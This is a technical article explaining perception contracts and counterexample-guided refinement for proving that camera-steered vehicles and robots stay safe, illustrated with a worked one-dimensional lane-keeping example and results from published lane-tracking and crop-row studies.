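# Counterexample-guided refinement of perception contracts for closed-loop safety

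## Perception contracts and the closed-loop safety question

A perception contract specifies, for each true state of an autonomous system, the set of state estimates that its perception software may produce from sensor data. Engineers use these contracts to prove that a car, drone or aircraft that steers by camera stays safe, without analysing the neural networks that process the images. Much of the work comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues replaced the perception software of a lane-keeping car and a farm robot with a simpler set-valued function, then verified the rest of the system (*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, 2021). *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name, and later work applied the method to aircraft landing,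 drone racing and formation flight.

The first contract fitted to data is usually too loose, permitting reports so wrong that safety can't be proved. Counterexample-guided refinement fixes this in rounds. In each round, a checker searches for a state and a permitted report that together lead to a violation. Any counterexample it finds guides the next change to either the contract or the conditions under which safety is claimed.

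### A car that steers by camera

In the lane-keeping system of Hsieh and colleagues, the state $x$ consists of the car's position on the road and its heading. A camera takes a picture, LaneNet (a neural network for lane detection) marks the pixels that belong to lane lines, and a curve-fitting step turns those pixels into two numbers: the car's sideways offset $d$ from the lane centre and the angle $\psi$ between its heading and the lane. The Stanley controller, a standard rule for following a path, computes a steering angle from these numbers and the speed $v$:

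$$\delta = \psi + \arctan(K d / v),$$

with a constant gain $K$ and a cap on the angle. A textbook model of vehicle motion gives the state one time step later, and the cycle starts again.

The whole chain from camera to $(d, \psi)$ is the observer. Its report depends on the true state and also on the environment parameters $e$, such as lighting, road surface and the type of lane marking, so it is a function $o(x, e)$. With $g$ for the controller and $f$ for the dynamics, the closed loop is

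$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(o(x_t, e))).$$

Some authors fold $g$ into $f$, which changes nothing of substance.

Whether the car is safe depends on where it is when a perception error occurs and on which errors follow, so an error figure for the observer alone does not settle the question. Astorga and colleagues use a gain of 0.45, time steps of 0.05 seconds and a minimum speed of 2.5 metres per second. At that speed, a car might be parallel to the lane and one metre to the right of its centre. If the observer estimates this position correctly, the controller steers about 10 degrees to the left, and the car moves 2.2 centimetres back towards the centre in one step. If glare leads the observer to place the car one metre to the left of centre, the same controller moves it 2.2 centimetres towards the edge. One such error does little harm, but a long run of them takes the car out of its lane.

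The safety requirement is a set $R$ of states, here those within half a lane width of the centre. An execution is the sequence of states that the loop produces from some initial state in some environment. The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the system can be in at that time, over all initial states in a set $X_0$ and all environments in a set $E$. Tools usually compute an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If this larger set lies inside $R$, the system is safe. If some of it lies outside $R$, the system may still be safe, because it may never reach those outside states.

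There is also a way to prove safety without following the system through time. An invariant is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves. An invariant that contains $X_0$ and lies inside $R$ settles the matter for every future step. (Astorga and colleagues call this an inductive invariant and use the bare word for any set that contains all reachable states.)

The closed-loop safety question is then: for which initial states and which environments does every execution stay inside $R$?

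This model simplifies the observer to a fixed function with no memory, which suits a filter less well than a network that processes one image at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, analysed a racing drone whose position estimates come from a particle filter, an algorithm that carries information over from earlier images. They sampled these estimates along the drone's reference path so that the data would resemble what the filter produces in flight. This is a sensible workaround, but the estimates still depend on more than $x$ and $e$.

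### Why the observer has no specification

Verification tools can work with the controller and the dynamics because these are code and equations. The observer is harder to specify. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a lane, and hence which output is right for a given image, even though it is easy to require that a car stay in its lane. Astorga and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the camera, since no formal description exists of the images it can capture in a given true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) note in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that two off-the-shelf networks, LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, also lack error specifications.

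Neural-network verifiers, an obvious candidate for checking perception, prove statements of the form "every input in this set gives an output in that set". They have grown much stronger, and the problems in their annual contest include an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But most of the contest's image problems concern local robustness, which means proving that the answer stays the same when the pixels of one given picture change slightly. A lane detector could pass every such test and still misplace the car by a metre in every picture. The contest's object detector is also a cut-down YOLO that works on images of only 52 by 52 pixels. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) adds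 that bounds on pixel changes miss the low-dimensional structure of many real-world effects. A shift in viewpoint, for example, alters thousands of pixels at once, but a few numbers can describe the change.

To state that an estimate is *correct*, a verifier needs a mathematical link from state to image. Some researchers supply one by training a generative network to draw the image that belongs to each state. In one contest benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network has to recover that distance. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have taken this approach furthest, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They completely resolved an emergency-braking problem for 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, using 1,043 GPU-hours. Their guarantee covers the generative network, and they state that nothing formally connects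 that network to the camera. They also describe the vision-based case as still largely open.

Verifying full pipelines is further off. The landing system that Li and colleagues studied passes each camera image through a network that finds key points on the runway, then uses a geometric algorithm to compute the aircraft's pose from them. In 2023 they judged such pipelines to be well beyond the reach of network verifiers, and the 2026 contest problems give little reason to revise that judgment.

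### The contract and its two conditions

A perception contract relates the true state to the reported one without referring to pixels, and treats everything in between as a black box. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, stress that a contract is therefore not an input-output specification that a network verifier could check. The true state comes from a simulator or from extra instruments on a test vehicle, and is not an input of the network.

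Formally, a contract is a map $M$ that assigns to each state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted reports. Li and colleagues define it relative to a set of initial states $\tilde X_0$, a larger set of states $\tilde X$ and a set of environments $\tilde E$, and impose two conditions on it.

The real observer conforms to the contract if its report $o(x, e)$ lies in $M(x)$ for every $x$ in $\tilde X$ and every $e$ in $\tilde E$.

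Correctness means that the closed loop satisfies $R$ from every initial state in $\tilde X_0$ when the contract replaces the observer. The loop then has many possible next states instead of one:

$$x_{t+1} \in \{\, f(x_t, g(y)) : y \in M(x_t) \,\}.$$

The system must stay inside $R$ even if an adversary chooses which permitted report it receives at each step. This condition concerns a control system with bounded, state-dependent sensor error and does not involve the network or the camera. Researchers have spent decades developing methods to verify such systems.

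Enlarging $M(x)$ can never break conformance or help correctness, and shrinking it can never break correctness or help conformance. Hsieh and colleagues describe the two extremes. If $M(x)$ contains every conceivable report, any observer conforms, but almost nothing can be proved. If $M$ is exactly the observer, conformance is trivial, but the proof again requires analysing the network.

For a given set of environments $\tilde E$, the smallest conformant contract permits in each state only the reports that the observer makes there in some environment of $\tilde E$. If this contract fails the correctness check, tightening cannot help, and the safety claim must cover fewer initial states or environments. The check can fail even if the system is safe in each fixed environment, because the contract permits the worst report from bright sun at one step and the worst from fog at the next. For the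 same reason, a successful proof also covers an environment that changes during the run, as long as it stays within $\tilde E$.

The room between the two conditions varies with the state. Astorga and colleagues observe that a car in mid-lane and parallel to the road tolerates a large error, while one near the edge tolerates much less. A single error bound for all states must be small enough for the least tolerant state, yet large enough to cover the observer's worst error. Mitra and colleagues report that such uniform bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as conditions vary more. Letting the centre and size of $M(x)$ change with $x$ makes the method more widely applicable.

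### Why the two conditions suffice

Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues justifies this approach. Suppose $\tilde X$ contains every state that the real system can reach from $\tilde X_0$ in the environments $\tilde E$. If $M$ satisfies conformance and correctness, then the real system, with its real observer, satisfies $R$.

Let $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ be any execution of the real system in an environment $e$ from $\tilde E$. The proof uses induction on time to show that each $x_t$ is in the set of states that the loop running on the contract can reach at time $t$.

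- At time 0 this holds because both loops start from the same initial states.
- Suppose it holds at time $t$. The state $x_t$ lies in $\tilde X$ by assumption, so by conformance the report $o(x_t, e)$ lies in $M(x_t)$. The adversary could therefore have picked exactly this report. Hence $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(o(x_t, e)))$ is one of the next states that the contract loop permits, and the claim holds at time $t+1$.

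By correctness the reachable sets of the contract loop all lie inside $R$, so the execution does too.

The proposition requires $\tilde X$ to contain the reachable states of the real system, which are the states one is trying to bound. Li and colleagues concede that this may look circular, but they answer that the first $\tilde X$ can be very crude. For example, a car that never exceeds 3 metres per second is within 60 metres of its starting point after 20 seconds, whatever its observer outputs. With a contract that conforms on that crude set, one can then prove the far stronger statement that the car stays within 2 metres of the lane centre. This takes more data, because the observer has to conform even in states that the car never visits, including some where the camera points away from the road.

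One can also avoid the circle entirely, as Miao and colleagues do, by placing both conditions on a single set $R$ that is to be an invariant. For every $x$ in $R$, the observer's reports lie in $M(x)$, and every report in $M(x)$ leads to a next state in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ then stays there, so the argument doesn't need a reachable set. Similarly, in the proposition above, correctness already keeps the contract loop inside $R$, so conformance on $R$ is enough for the induction. For lane keeping, that means collecting data across the width of the lane and at every heading and speed that $R$ includes. The one-step version is more demanding in another respect, because its $R$ has to be an invariant and not just a set of acceptable states. A car at the edge of its lane and pointing outwards is still in the lane but will soon leave it, so the set of all states within the lane is not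 an invariant.

### Two uses of the name

Papers define "contract" differently. For Astorga and colleagues, a perception contract is any predicate on pairs of true and estimated values that preserves a given invariant. This definition requires only correctness, and their main theorem assumes conformance separately. A predicate that permits no reports would therefore count as a contract, which is why their synthesis problem also requires the contract to include a given set of observed pairs. Li and colleagues include both conditions in the definition, so a map that they have only fitted to data is a "candidate" until the check succeeds. It is least confusing to call the map $M$ a contract regardless of what has been shown about it, and to treat conformance and correctness as two claims that each need their own evidence.

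Correctness and conformance rest on different kinds of evidence. Correctness is a mathematical statement about $f$, $g$ and $M$ that a tool can prove. Conformance concerns the real camera and the real network, and Astorga and colleagues say that no formal proof of it is possible. It rests on samples, which support it at best with a stated probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes perception contracts as *assuming* a bound on the estimator's accuracy, and this description fits most published results.

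### The loop in outline

Finding a map that meets both conditions takes repeated attempts, and the published algorithms share a common shape.

1. Fit. Run the observer on many states and environments for which the true state is known, and fit a contract $M$ to its reports.
2. Check. Replace the observer by $M$ and test correctness, either by computing reachable sets or by asking a constraint solver for a permitted report that leads out of the invariant.
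3. Read the counterexample. If the check fails, find out whether the real observer could produce the offending reports or whether only the contract permits them.
4. Refine. Tighten the contract, split the initial states into smaller sets, or drop some environments, and return to the first or second step.

Astorga and colleagues refine the contract and keep the invariant fixed within a run. A solver returns a bad pair of true and estimated values, and a learning algorithm proposes a new contract that excludes it. This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Li and colleagues keep the same fitting method but change what they fit the contract to. When a computed reachable set lies partly outside $R$, their algorithm splits the initial states and shrinks the set of environments towards a single nominal environment in which they assume the system works. This is closer to counterexample-guided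 abstraction refinement (CEGAR), although their algorithm does not separately test counterexamples on the real observer. It reports a counterexample only when the whole computed reachable set is outside $R$ at some time.

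## One run of the loop on a one-dimensional example

This example is invented for illustration, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A car has to stay within one metre of the centre of its lane. Its state is a single number, the lateral offset $x$ in metres, positive to the right. At each step the controller moves the car sideways by half the offset that the observer reports, so the next offset is

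$$x' = x - 0.5\,y.$$

If the report $y$ is always correct, each step halves the offset and the car is safe. Miao and colleagues explicitly assume safety under perfect perception in their method. Confirming this first is useful because the observer would not be the cause of a failure at this stage.

Real reports contain an error $w$:

$$y = x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.2 + 1.2\,e\,|x|.$$

The environment parameter $e$ is the strength of the glare, from 0 (none, the nominal environment) to 1. The error has a fixed part of 0.2 metres, present in any light, and a part that grows with the glare and the distance from the centre. The error's position within this range depends on other features of the scene, such as the side the light comes from, and both extremes occur at every offset and every level of glare. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based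 Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also write a report as the true value plus an error, and they observe that the size of the error is often more closely related to the state than to time.

### The first round

The first contract has to cover every level of glare. At offset $x$, it permits any report within $0.2 + 1.2|x|$ of the truth. This bound is exact here, so the contract is the smallest one the observer conforms to. In a real project, the bound would be an estimate from samples.

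The correctness check asks whether the set $|x| \le 1$ is an invariant when an adversary picks the reports. Substituting the report into the update gives $x' = 0.5x - 0.5w$. For a car on the right, the worst error is the most negative one, which makes the car seem further left than it is. The worst next offset, for a given level of glare, is therefore

$$0.5|x| + 0.5\,(0.2 + 1.2\,e\,|x|) = 0.1 + (0.5 + 0.6e)\,|x|.$$

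At $|x| = 1$ and $e = 1$ this comes to 1.2, so the check fails. The counterexample is the pair $x = 1$, $y = -0.4$. The car is 1 metre right of centre, but the observer estimates that it is 0.4 metres left of centre, so the controller moves it 0.2 metres further right.

The next offset stays within one metre as long as the error towards the far side is no larger than $2 - |x|$. The controller can therefore tolerate an error of 2 metres in the middle of the lane but only 1 metre at the edge, where the observer can be wrong by 1.4 metres. The tolerable error equals the observer's largest possible error at $|x| = 9/11$, or about 0.82 metres. Closer to the centre than that, no single report can take the car out of the lane.

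By construction, the real observer outputs $-0.4$ at $x = 1$ when the glare is strongest and comes from the wrong side, so the counterexample is real. The contract is already as tight as conformance allows. A proof therefore requires giving something up, and each of the three repairs below gives up something different.

### Repair (a): remove the strongest glare

Suppose the safety claim covers only $e \le 0.5$. The refitted contract permits errors up to $0.2 + 0.6|x|$, and the worst next offset becomes $0.1 + 0.8|x|$. This is 0.9 at $|x| = 1$, the edge of the permitted range, so the check passes. The observer conforms to the new contract in every remaining environment. A car that starts within one metre of the centre therefore stays within one metre indefinitely, even if the glare changes from step to step, as long as it never exceeds 0.5.

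The proof does not cover stronger glare, although it could have covered some of it. The condition $0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6e \le 1$ holds for every $e$ up to $2/3$, so halving the range to $e \le 1/2$ excluded a quarter of the environments for which the same proof would have worked. The fact that a finished run excludes an environment does not show that the environment is dangerous.

A few more rounds would recover most of the difference. The bound $e \le 0.75$ fails, with a worst case of 1.05, but $e \le 0.625$ passes, with 0.975. Further bisection approaches $2/3$, although each round requires another contract and another check. At $2/3$ itself the worst case is exactly 1, which leaves no margin for an error in the fitted bound. Li and colleagues automate this kind of repair, but it may not always finish. For example, if the fixed error were 1 metre instead of 0.2, only $e = 0$ would pass, and repeated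 halving would never reach it.

### Repair (b): keep every environment and shrink the states

An engineer may not be free to exclude glare, since the car will meet it anyway. The natural alternative is to claim safety only for cars that keep closer to the centre, where the observer's errors are smaller. For some $c$ below 1, the set $|x| \le c$ would have to be an invariant with $e = 1$:

$$0.1 + 1.1\,c \le c.$$

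No $c \ge 0$ satisfies this. In the worst case, each step multiplies the offset by 1.1 and then adds 0.1, so the car moves farther out from any position.

Sets of other shapes, such as lopsided ones or ones with gaps, don't work either. This follows from results in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* by Wang and Axehill (2026), who study systems whose next state is an uncertain matrix times the current state plus an uncertain disturbance. The example is the one-dimensional case, with a factor anywhere between $0.5 - 0.6e$ and $0.5 + 0.6e$ and a disturbance within $\pm 0.1$. For every such system, they prove that the permitted states contain a largest invariant set, which may be empty. This set is convex if the set of permitted states is convex, and symmetric about zero if the permitted states and the disturbances both are. In one dimension, it must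 therefore be either empty or an interval centred on zero. Since no such interval works, the largest invariant set is empty, and with all the glare included the car has no starting position from which it stays safe forever.

The failure depends on how the error grows, which the counterexample does not reveal. Change the error bound to $0.2 + 1.2\,e\,x^2$. At $x = 1$ and $e = 1$ nothing is different: the observer can still report $-0.4$, and the car still ends up at 1.2. But the condition on $c$ is now

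$$0.1 + 0.5c + 0.6c^2 \le c,$$

and every $c$ from $1/3$ to $1/2$ satisfies it. A car that starts within half a metre of the centre is then safe in any glare. The same pair of numbers came back from the checker in both versions, yet shrinking the states is useless in one and succeeds in the other. To choose between the repairs, one needs the error over the whole lane, and a single bad point will not supply it.

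### Repair (c): cut the offending reports out of the contract

The third option is to edit the contract and keep the states and environments the same. At each offset, the edit removes every report that would send the car beyond one metre. At $x = 1$, the original contract permits reports from $-0.4$ to $2.4$, and the edited one permits reports from $0$ to $2.4$. The contract stays the same for offsets below 0.82 metres.

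The check now passes because the deletions removed every report that could make it fail. But the observer still makes those reports, so it no longer conforms to the contract, and the proof no longer applies to the real car.

Sampling may not make this obvious. If we draw the offset, the glare and the position of the error within its range uniformly at random, only about one report in 600 falls outside the edited contract, so a test that requires 99 per cent conformance would accept the contract. Yet if full glare comes steadily from the wrong side, the real car can start in the exact centre of the lane and leave it on the eighth step. The first seven reports on that run satisfy the edited contract, and the single violation on the eighth is enough to take the car out of the lane. Violations are rare across the whole sample, but they are certain under those conditions near the edge of the lane,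 and the car's own errors bring it there.

Published methods use the safety requirement to decide what a contract permits. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues fit the centre of each permitted set to data, make the set as large as safety allows, and then measure how often the real reports fall inside it. In regions where some training images already lead to violations, Astorga and colleagues ask for a contract that includes only the safe images. Both approaches are legitimate as long as the edited contract is read as a requirement for the observer to meet, not as a description of what the observer does. Such a contract is useful for testing a better network or for monitoring the present one on a vehicle with extra instruments.

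There are two ways to turn the edit into a valid proof for the car. The first would have worked if the deleted reports had been spurious, meaning that a loose fit permitted them but the observer never made them. The observer would then still have conformed to the contract after the deletion. The second is to find the conditions that produce the reports and exclude them. In this example all of the reports come from glare above $2/3$, so excluding that glare restores conformance. This is repair (a) with the exact limit.

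### Why a smaller set can be harder to prove

With repair (a), where $e \le 0.5$, the set $|x| \le 1$ passed the check. A smaller set can still fail, even though the observer is more accurate near the centre. For example, if the set is $|x| \le 0.3$, the error at $x = 0.3$ can be $-0.38$. The observer's estimate is then $-0.08$, and the car moves out to 0.34, which is outside the set. The check fails, although the car is in no danger.

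The condition for the set $|x| \le c$ to be invariant is $0.1 + 0.8c \le c$, which holds only for $c \ge 0.5$. Smaller sets fail because of the fixed error of 0.2 metres, which can make the controller move the car by up to 0.1 metres even when the car is in the centre of the lane. The pull back towards the centre is strong enough to cancel that push only when the car is at least half a metre away. Wang and Axehill's results give the same figure, calculated as the disturbance divided by one minus the largest factor, $0.1/(1 - 0.8)$. They also imply that every non-empty closed invariant here contains the whole interval from $-0.5$ to $0.5$.

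For a general upper limit on the glare, the smallest invariant has half-width $0.1/(0.5 - 0.6e)$:

| Strongest glare allowed | Half-width of the smallest invariant (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 5/6 or more | none exists |

Between $2/3$ and $5/6$, the car stays within a fixed distance of the centre, but that distance is more than the lane allows. A wider lane would solve the problem in this range, but no width is enough beyond $5/6$.

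So a counterexample on a small candidate set may call for a larger set, without changing the contract or the environments. Astorga and colleagues encountered this with an invariant that required the car to move closer to the centre at every step. Even a very accurate observer breaks it, because a car just to the right of the line may seem to be just to the left. They relaxed the condition so that it applies only beyond a chosen distance from the centre. In the example, with $e \le 0.5$, the smallest distance that works is again half a metre. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, similarly require a landing aircraft to converge only to within 3.6 metres of its reference path.

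### A short check can miss the failure

Many tools compute reachable sets up to a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, instead of looking for an invariant, and the two kinds of check can disagree. The table shows how the worst case develops from several starting offsets, in metres.

| Step | Start 0.5, $e = 1$ | Start 0, $e = 1$ | Start 1, $e = 0.5$ | Start 0, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
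| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.210 | 0.820 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.331 | 0.756 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 1.196 | 0.464 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| 5 | – | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.336 |
| 6 | – | 0.772 | 0.631 | 0.369 |
| 7 | – | 0.949 | 0.605 | 0.395 |
| 8 | – | 1.144 | 0.584 | 0.416 |

In full glare, a car that starts at 0.5 stays inside the limit for three steps and leaves on the fourth. A three-step reachability check on all starts with $|x| \le 0.5$ therefore passes without excluding any glare, while the invariant check fails. Both results are correct, because the reachability check covers only three steps and the invariant check covers any number. A reader who sees only "verified safe" could mistake the three-step result for a guarantee over all steps. A bare pass or fail would also omit the warning that the car's last offset before leaving is 0.997.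 With $e = 0.5$, the worst case from either start approaches half a metre but never crosses it, so a longer horizon makes no difference.

Wang and Axehill's procedure for finding the largest invariant starts with all the permitted states, keeps those from which every possible next state is also in the set, and repeats this on the states that remain. After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are exactly the starts that are safe for $k$ steps. With $e = 1$, the half-width falls from 1 to 0.818, 0.653 and 0.503 in the first three rounds, so the set still just includes the start at 0.5. The half-width is 0.366 after the fourth round and 0.026 after the seventh, and the eighth round leaves no states. The procedure can stop when a round removes no states, because the remaining set is then the largest invariant. With $e \le 0.5$, this happens in the first round.

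The required horizon depends on the task. An aircraft on final approach touches down after a roughly known time, so a check that covers the whole descent is enough. Lane keeping has no such end point, so a bounded check needs either an invariant that guarantees safety after the horizon or an explicit time limit in the safety claim.

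## What to fix before the first round

Before a refinement loop can start, an engineer has to settle whether the controller is safe at all, how to check correctness, what form the contract takes, and what the loop may change when a check fails. The order matters because each decision narrows the options for the next.

### Safety with perfect perception

The first task is to prove that the controller keeps the system safe when every perception report is correct. If the correct report leads the system out of the proposed invariant from some state inside it, every contract that permits that report fails in that state, however tight the contract is. A contract that excludes the correct report could still pass, but the real observer would conform to it only if it always erred in a helpful direction there. Improving the network until it reported that state correctly would then invalidate the proof.

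For lane keeping, the main step is short. Hsieh and colleagues use a speed of 2.8 metres per second, a gain of 0.45 and time steps of 0.1 seconds. With correct reports, the front wheels always point towards the centre line at an angle of $\arctan(0.45\,d/2.8)$, and the offset $d$ shrinks by about 4.5 per cent in each step. They warn that a continuous-time proof does not automatically carry over to discrete steps, because the car can cross the line and end up further out on the other side, but these constants are far too small for that to happen.

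The proof also depends on the vehicle model. Astorga and colleagues require the model to reproduce every move the real vehicle can make, so a model for wet roads has to allow a range of skids instead of a single next state. The loop reuses this model in every round and tests only the observer against data, so it will not reveal an error in the model.

A loop that shrinks the set of environments needs a further assumption about the actual perception software. Li and colleagues assume that, in the nominal environment, the system running this software is safe from at least one initial state. Otherwise, the loop would shrink the set towards an environment in which the system fails from every initial state.

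### The correctness check

A one-step invariant check covers any number of steps, but someone has to supply the invariant. If the check fails, it returns a specific state and report that an engineer can compare with real images.

Computing reachable sets up to a fixed time avoids the search for an invariant and can handle requirements that change over time. In the landing system of Li and colleagues, the aircraft has to stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink as it approaches the runway. But a failed check returns a set of states that is partly outside a box, and it may be hard to tell which reports caused the failure. Even if the contract is good, the set may be too large because the over-approximation is coarse.

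The third option is to check that a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of distance from the goal, decreases everywhere outside a target region. This also proves convergence. Li and colleagues suggest starting with the function already used to prove the ideal controller stable with perfect perception.

### The contract's shape

The simplest shape in use is a ball whose centre and radius are functions of the true state. Regression on sampled reports gives both functions, and Li and colleagues fitted such contracts for systems with 6 and 12 state variables. But a ball is convex and has the same radius in every direction, so if the observer's errors lie in a long thin band or in two separate clusters, the ball also permits many reports that the observer never makes.

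A piecewise affine contract divides the states into cells and fits a separate linear rule for the centre in each cell. An engineer can read off the observer's bias in each cell. But the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Decision trees over linear constraints take longer to learn than a ball takes to fit, but they can describe non-convex sets, so they can include scattered safe reports and leave out the dangerous ones between them. Astorga and colleagues chose them for this reason, and kept the constraints linear so that a solver could still check the result.

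Newer work obtains the bounds from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out data to calculate a bound that a new error stays below with a chosen probability. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes one bound per region of the state space. On mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley, these bounds led to significantly smaller reachable sets than time-dependent bounds. Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to choose the regions that make the bounds as tight as possible. These methods suit a project that needs a stated probability from the start.

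A contract of any shape can be sized from the data or from the safety requirement. Fitting the size to data gives a known rate of conformance, but the contract may fail the correctness check. A contract sized from the safety requirement is correct by construction, but it is not known in advance how many real reports it covers.

### What the loop may change

A failed check leaves five things to adjust: the contract, the initial states, the environments, the invariant and the controller.

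As in the one-dimensional example, tightening the contract can break conformance, and dropping initial states or environments narrows the claim. Dropping environments also requires someone to recognise the excluded conditions in operation. A limit on sun angle is easy to enforce, but a limit on glare at the lens may not be. The loop also cannot exclude a condition that nobody has listed, and Miao and colleagues rely on domain experts to list the dominant factors.

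Changing the invariant can make a proof succeed without reducing safety if the old invariant was stricter than the requirement. Changing the controller takes more work, since the proof for perfect perception has to be repeated. Miao and colleagues changed the controller in a vision-based cruise control by adding a module that estimates which true states could have produced the current report and makes the controller act on the riskiest of them. The module preserved safety in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios that had previously ended in violations, and the corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average. This result is empirical and has no closed-loop proof.

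Writing down the smallest acceptable claim before the first round is worthwhile because a loop allowed to shrink the sets of both states and environments can often reach a claim that passes but may be too narrow to be useful.

### The largest safe contract in one pass

Hsieh and colleagues built contracts, which they call approximate abstractions of perception, without a refinement loop. These contracts are piecewise affine and use a one-step check, and the safety requirement determines their size. Later algorithms improve on this construction.

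The method starts with an invariant $I$ that holds under perfect perception and divides it into cells $X_i$. For each state $x$, let $m^*(x)$ be the correct report. In each cell, linear regression on pairs of correct and actual reports gives a matrix $A_i$ and a vector $b_i$, and the contract permits every report within a radius $r_i$ of the fitted centre:

$$M(x) = \{\, y : \|y - (A_i\, m^*(x) + b_i)\| \le r_i \,\}.$$

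The training data do not set the radius. Instead, the optimisation solver Gurobi searches the whole cell for the unsafe report closest to the centre:

$$r_i^* = \min_{x,\,y} \|y - (A_i\, m^*(x) + b_i)\| \quad \text{subject to } x \in X_i,\; f(x, g(y)) \notin I.$$

Program analysis first translates each branch of the controller's code into constraints for the solver. Solvers return the minimum only to within a stated error, so the algorithm subtracts that error to keep $r_i$ strictly below $r_i^*$. The radius is infinite if no unsafe report exists, and the contract then permits every report. If the fitted centre is unsafe, no ball around it is safe, so the contract permits none.

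Every contract built this way preserves the invariant. The researchers checked this again with CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, because code can differ from the equations. For example, the controller's arctangent has to use a library function that avoids division by zero.

The remaining step is to measure how often the real observer's reports fall inside the contract, a rate Hsieh and colleagues call precision. They tested at least 300 images per cell, so for each cell they can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. They caution that precision is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, because nobody knows how often it will meet each state and environment.

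### Lane-tracking and crop-row results

The first test used a simulated Polaris GEM e2 electric car with LaneNet and the Stanley controller, in a lane 4 metres wide. The cells covered offsets up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees. Images came from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The invariant required that the combined error $V = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$, where $d$ is the offset in metres and $\psi$ is the heading in radians, never increase between steps.

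Hsieh and colleagues compared grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells. Building all the contracts for the finest grid took 18 to 23 minutes. Several of its cells reached a precision above 90 per cent. Finer cells help because a linear rule fits a smaller region better, and because the worst state in a cell, which determines the radius for the whole cell, affects fewer neighbours. Precision also rose when the test images came only from the two-lane road, because the reports varied less.

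Precision was low in two kinds of state. In the first, the car was far from the centre of the lane and pointing further out. This is a real weakness. Astorga and colleagues, who studied the same kind of system, report that LaneNet often fails in such positions and that the controller then steers the car off the road. In the second, the car was in the middle of the lane and parallel to it, which is about the safest state possible.

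The second test used a farm robot that drives between crop rows 0.76 metres apart. It had a different network (ResNet-18), different dynamics and a modified controller, and the images covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The pattern was almost identical to the first test's. Precision was better on finer grids, and it was low both near the ideal path and in the dangerous corners.

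Hsieh and colleagues also ran the car 50 times for three seconds each, replacing LaneNet with random reports drawn from their coarsest contract. On average, the actual tracking error was close to the real system's. But random draws are weak evidence about the worst reports the contract permits, and the runs started 0.6 to 0.9 metres from the centre, away from the cells where the contract fits worst.

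### Why the safest states score worst

A car that is already in the right place can hardly avoid a small increase in its error, which is why Astorga and colleagues relaxed their invariant. In the lane-tracking test, a car that is parallel to the lane and slightly to the right of its centre has to steer left or straight ahead, because any steering to the right increases $V$. The correct steering angle is $\arctan(0.45\,d/2.8)$, where $d$ is the offset, so if the reported offset is correct, the car can tolerate a heading error of at most that size in the wrong direction. This limit is 9.1 degrees at an offset of one metre, 0.9 degrees at ten centimetres and 0.09 degrees at one centimetre. At the exact centre of the lane, the steering must be perfect. The contract's radius therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and where LaneNet has a bias, even the contract's fitted centre can be unsafe, which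 leaves the contract empty.

Comparing two error functions confirms this explanation. Hsieh and colleagues showed in the 2021 version of their work that when the error is $|d|$ alone, precision is low in a band along the centre line at every heading. When the error is $|\psi + \arctan(Kd/v)|$, the band runs diagonally, through the states in which the controller would steer straight ahead. Both bands lie along the states where the chosen error is already zero and cannot decrease.

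They then tried a looser invariant, $V \le 1.27$, which lets the car move freely as long as the combined error stays below a fixed limit. The low values disappeared in mid-lane but remained in the dangerous corners. The car can move sideways by at most 0.28 metres in one step, so near the centre no single report can take it past the limit, and the contract there permits any report.

The looser set includes cars in mid-lane with headings of up to 73 degrees, but the grid stops at 15. Perception reports that result in full steering lock can turn an aligned car past 15 degrees in three steps, and the contract has no rule for the states beyond that. A complete proof needs cells for those headings too.

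### When the largest safe set misses the data

If many real reports fall outside the ball, the method has no further step to try, because the radius is already as large as safety allows and a smaller one would cover even fewer reports. We also can't tell from the low precision whether the missed reports are dangerous or merely lie outside a badly shaped set.

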